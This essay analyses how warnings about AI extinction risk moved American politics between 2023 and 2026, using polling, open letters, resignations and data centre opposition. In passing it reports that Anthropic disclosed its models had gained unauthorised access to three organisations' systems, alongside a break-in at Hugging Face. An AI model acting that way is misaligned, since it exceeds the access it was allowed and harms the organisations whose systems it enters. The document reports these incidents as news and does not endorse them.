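American voters were more receptive to the statement than the White House press corps had been. In a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 70 per cent of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 76 per cent thought that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) gives the second figure by party as 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the true level of support was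 probably lower. Even so, a politician who repeated the statement that summer would not have contradicted most voters.

### Two quieter years

The warnings then lost political influence. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg reports that his post drew 6.1 million views, but it led to little action in Washington. By February 2025 the vice president, JD Vance, was openly dismissing worries about safety.

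In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title accurately summarizes its argument. The book became a bestseller, but no senator of Cruz's standing responded to it the way Cruz responded to Coxon a year later.

Some Republicans had already broken with the AI industry for other reasons. Earlier in 2025, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts how the Republican senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled against the plan. Ted Cruz, who supported it, tried to negotiate a compromise, but the Senate then rejected the plan 99 to 1. The dispute was mostly about states' powers, but it showed Republicans that they could oppose the industry and keep their seats.

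### From Mythos to Coxon

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) sets out the first few in a rapid series of events that year. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its model Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the world might have to pace the development of AI.

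A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The signers wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A policy expert who had talked to many of the signers said, "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

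The statement is the best evidence on whether AI companies' staff had become freer to speak. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatures from the day it appeared, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signers, or 24 per cent, were anonymous. Earlier in the year, employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter about military uses of AI, and Engadget reported that about half of the more than 450 signers withheld their names. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signers argued, much as Kuran might have, that the government's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

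The fall in anonymity suggests that signing had become less risky, but not necessarily that attitudes to extinction had changed. The military letter put pressure on employers who were negotiating with the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, so engineers at those companies needed little courage to sign it.

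The list also did not grow rapidly after it was published. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures on 2 August, and there were roughly 1,400 by September. About four fifths of the signers had joined before the public saw the statement, so any cascade must have taken place while the organisers were collecting names. The Google engineer Robert O'Callahan gave a simpler explanation in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), where he wrote that he signed the statement because he agreed with it.

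Politicians began to act before Jacob Coxon resigned. On 4 September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to agree on a joint framework for pacing development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). By then, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Common Dreams places their announcement in the week before Coxon's resignation and describes the two men as fighting a relatively lonely battle. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned the day before Coxon's post that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI.

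Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes much of the post's force to the support of Evan Hubinger, who added that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules.

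Sanders's bill came before Coxon, so Coxon did not change his mind but did give him a much larger audience. Cruz is the more interesting case, because he had defended the industry's position the year before. But the description "scary as hell" did not commit him to any policy.

Public debate about the subject continued after the September news coverage, though Trump had called the warnings a hoax within a week. AI researchers were still calling for a slowdown in November, and campaigners were still marching in London in December. The London protests drew about 1,000 people at most, a small number for a cause whose best-known post had 150 million views. The low turnout fits Trippenbach's finding that messages about extinction mobilise people poorly.

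### Did private opinion move?

Headlines in September made it seem that the public had suddenly become frightened of AI. Common Dreams reported that 63 per cent of Americans feared AI could end humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned about a threat to human survival.

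Comparing Quinnipiac's 73 per cent with either of two polls from 2023 doesn't show a trend, because all three questions were worded differently. In April 2023, 46 per cent of adults told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In July 2023, 76 per cent of voters said that AI could eventually threaten our existence. The YouGov figure would suggest a surge since then, and the July figure almost no change. Our World in Data notes that few sources track opinion about AI over time.

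In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" (YouGov, 2023). It repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov reports two for 2025.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
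| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The April 2023 survey took place within days of the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article. YouGov had no earlier result to compare it with, so it is unclear whether the warnings raised concern or people were already concerned. If the warnings did raise concern, the effect wore off, since concern fell by ten points over the next 20 months, more than sampling error can explain. Concern had regained most of that loss by June 2025, before the book, the break-in or Coxon's resignation, so none of those can explain the recovery. Even in April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

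The national figures also hide a political divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. In 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. This is the clearest sign that private opinion moved, though it did so among liberals but not conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of the population, their shift alone would raise the national figure by about 5 points. Some of them may also have answered this way to express dislike of an industry that had become close to Trump.

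YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap two weeks after Coxon's post, when 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In 2023 the shares had been almost the same. Voters were therefore dividing by party over extinction from AI while senators of both parties were becoming willing to discuss it.

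Pollsters have measured general unease about AI for longer. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. The rise coincided with both the spread of ChatGPT and the first famous warnings, and it is impossible to tell from Pew's question how much each contributed. The share was 52 per cent again in June 2026, after three more years of warnings.

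Other questions did show opinion getting worse before the summer of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. In November Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. But people can think badly of AI because of homework or electricity bills without thinking about extinction. Even in its September poll, Quinnipiac found people much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

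The public seems to have changed less than politicians did. In 2023 most voters already agreed that the risk of extinction deserved attention, while few American politicians would talk about it. Fear of ridicule is one explanation, and the threshold model depends on it. Politicians could also see that the subject won no votes. As late as June 2026, only 6 per cent of voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI among their top two issues. Senators who keep quiet about a subject because few voters care about it are giving their time to other issues rather than hiding a belief.

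If politicians feared ridicule, they should have started speaking once respected colleagues did, even if voters still didn't care. If they were waiting for voters, they should have started after voters began to care more about the issue. In September 2026 colleagues spoke and public attention surged in the same week, so the timing fits both explanations. Anonymous interviews with legislators before and after that week would have helped to tell them apart, but nobody seems to have done any.

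Coxon said that senior staff at the companies were milder in public than in private. Kuran's theory depends on such a gap, but it can't have been very wide at the top, because the heads of the three leading companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Since the estimates that shocked people in September 2026 had been public for years, much of what looked like experts breaking their silence was the public hearing them for the first time.

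### Why September 2026?

Coxon had little seniority and made no new argument, so neither can explain why his resignation had so much more effect than earlier ones. Among those who had resigned before him, Leike had run a major research programme, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about a million views in two days. Insiders' standing still mattered, because Hubinger's support made Coxon hard to dismiss as a disgruntled junior employee. But Hinton had higher standing than either man, and his warning in 2023 did not have this effect.

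Lichtenberg thinks political conditions had changed. Several pollsters found that in February and March 2026 opinion turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. By September, 77 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about rising electricity rates. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

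Anger over data centres could explain why politicians welcomed another reason to criticise AI companies. It is a less convincing explanation for the fear of extinction, because the anger crossed party lines but concern about extinction rose only among liberals. A pollster could test the connection by checking whether concern rose most where companies had proposed to build data centres.

The break-in at Hugging Face is more likely to have changed what insiders and officials were willing to say. Altman described its effect on him, and Euronews (2026) reports Coxon's view that such incidents had made agreements between American companies to slow down "more viable". Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. However, most people in Engagious's focus groups that summer had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, so it had probably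 not yet frightened the public. The break-in also did not start the movement towards pacing, since Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

Rapid progress in AI contributed to several of the other causes. Without more capable models, the break-in would not have happened, and Anthropic might not have called for a pause mechanism in June. Progress also made an old forecast easier to believe. But because progress was continuous, it can explain why people were ready to listen, not why the uproar came in that single week.

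Chance may explain the exact date. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can start because a few prominent accounts happen to share a post, and that it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. He is less convincing when he cites "over 100 million accounts" as a sign that the window had opened. The figure is the number of views, not accounts, and a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. Many of those people may have thought Coxon was talking nonsense.

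Nobody can calculate how much each cause contributed, because the events happened only once and so many causes came within a few months. The question may not even have an answer, as Granovetter's crowd shows. Nobody riots without the person whose threshold is 0, and only 50 people riot without the person whose threshold is 50. The full riot needs both of them, so the credit can't be sensibly divided. Coxon might have had no effect without the July statement, the break-in and three years of warnings from Hinton, and those might have led to much the same debate a few months later without Coxon.

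The early extreme warnings also influenced future AI safety researchers, and this effect is easier to trace. Before he joined Anthropic, Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped found in 2000 to speed up the development of AI and had later turned towards its dangers. Yudkowsky's arguments had by then been circulating for two decades among the kind of people who later took jobs in AI safety. Convincing a few of them did more to get extinction discussed in the Senate than the *Time* article did directly. This influence worked through persuasion, as Lehman insists it must, but the people persuaded were future researchers rather than voters.
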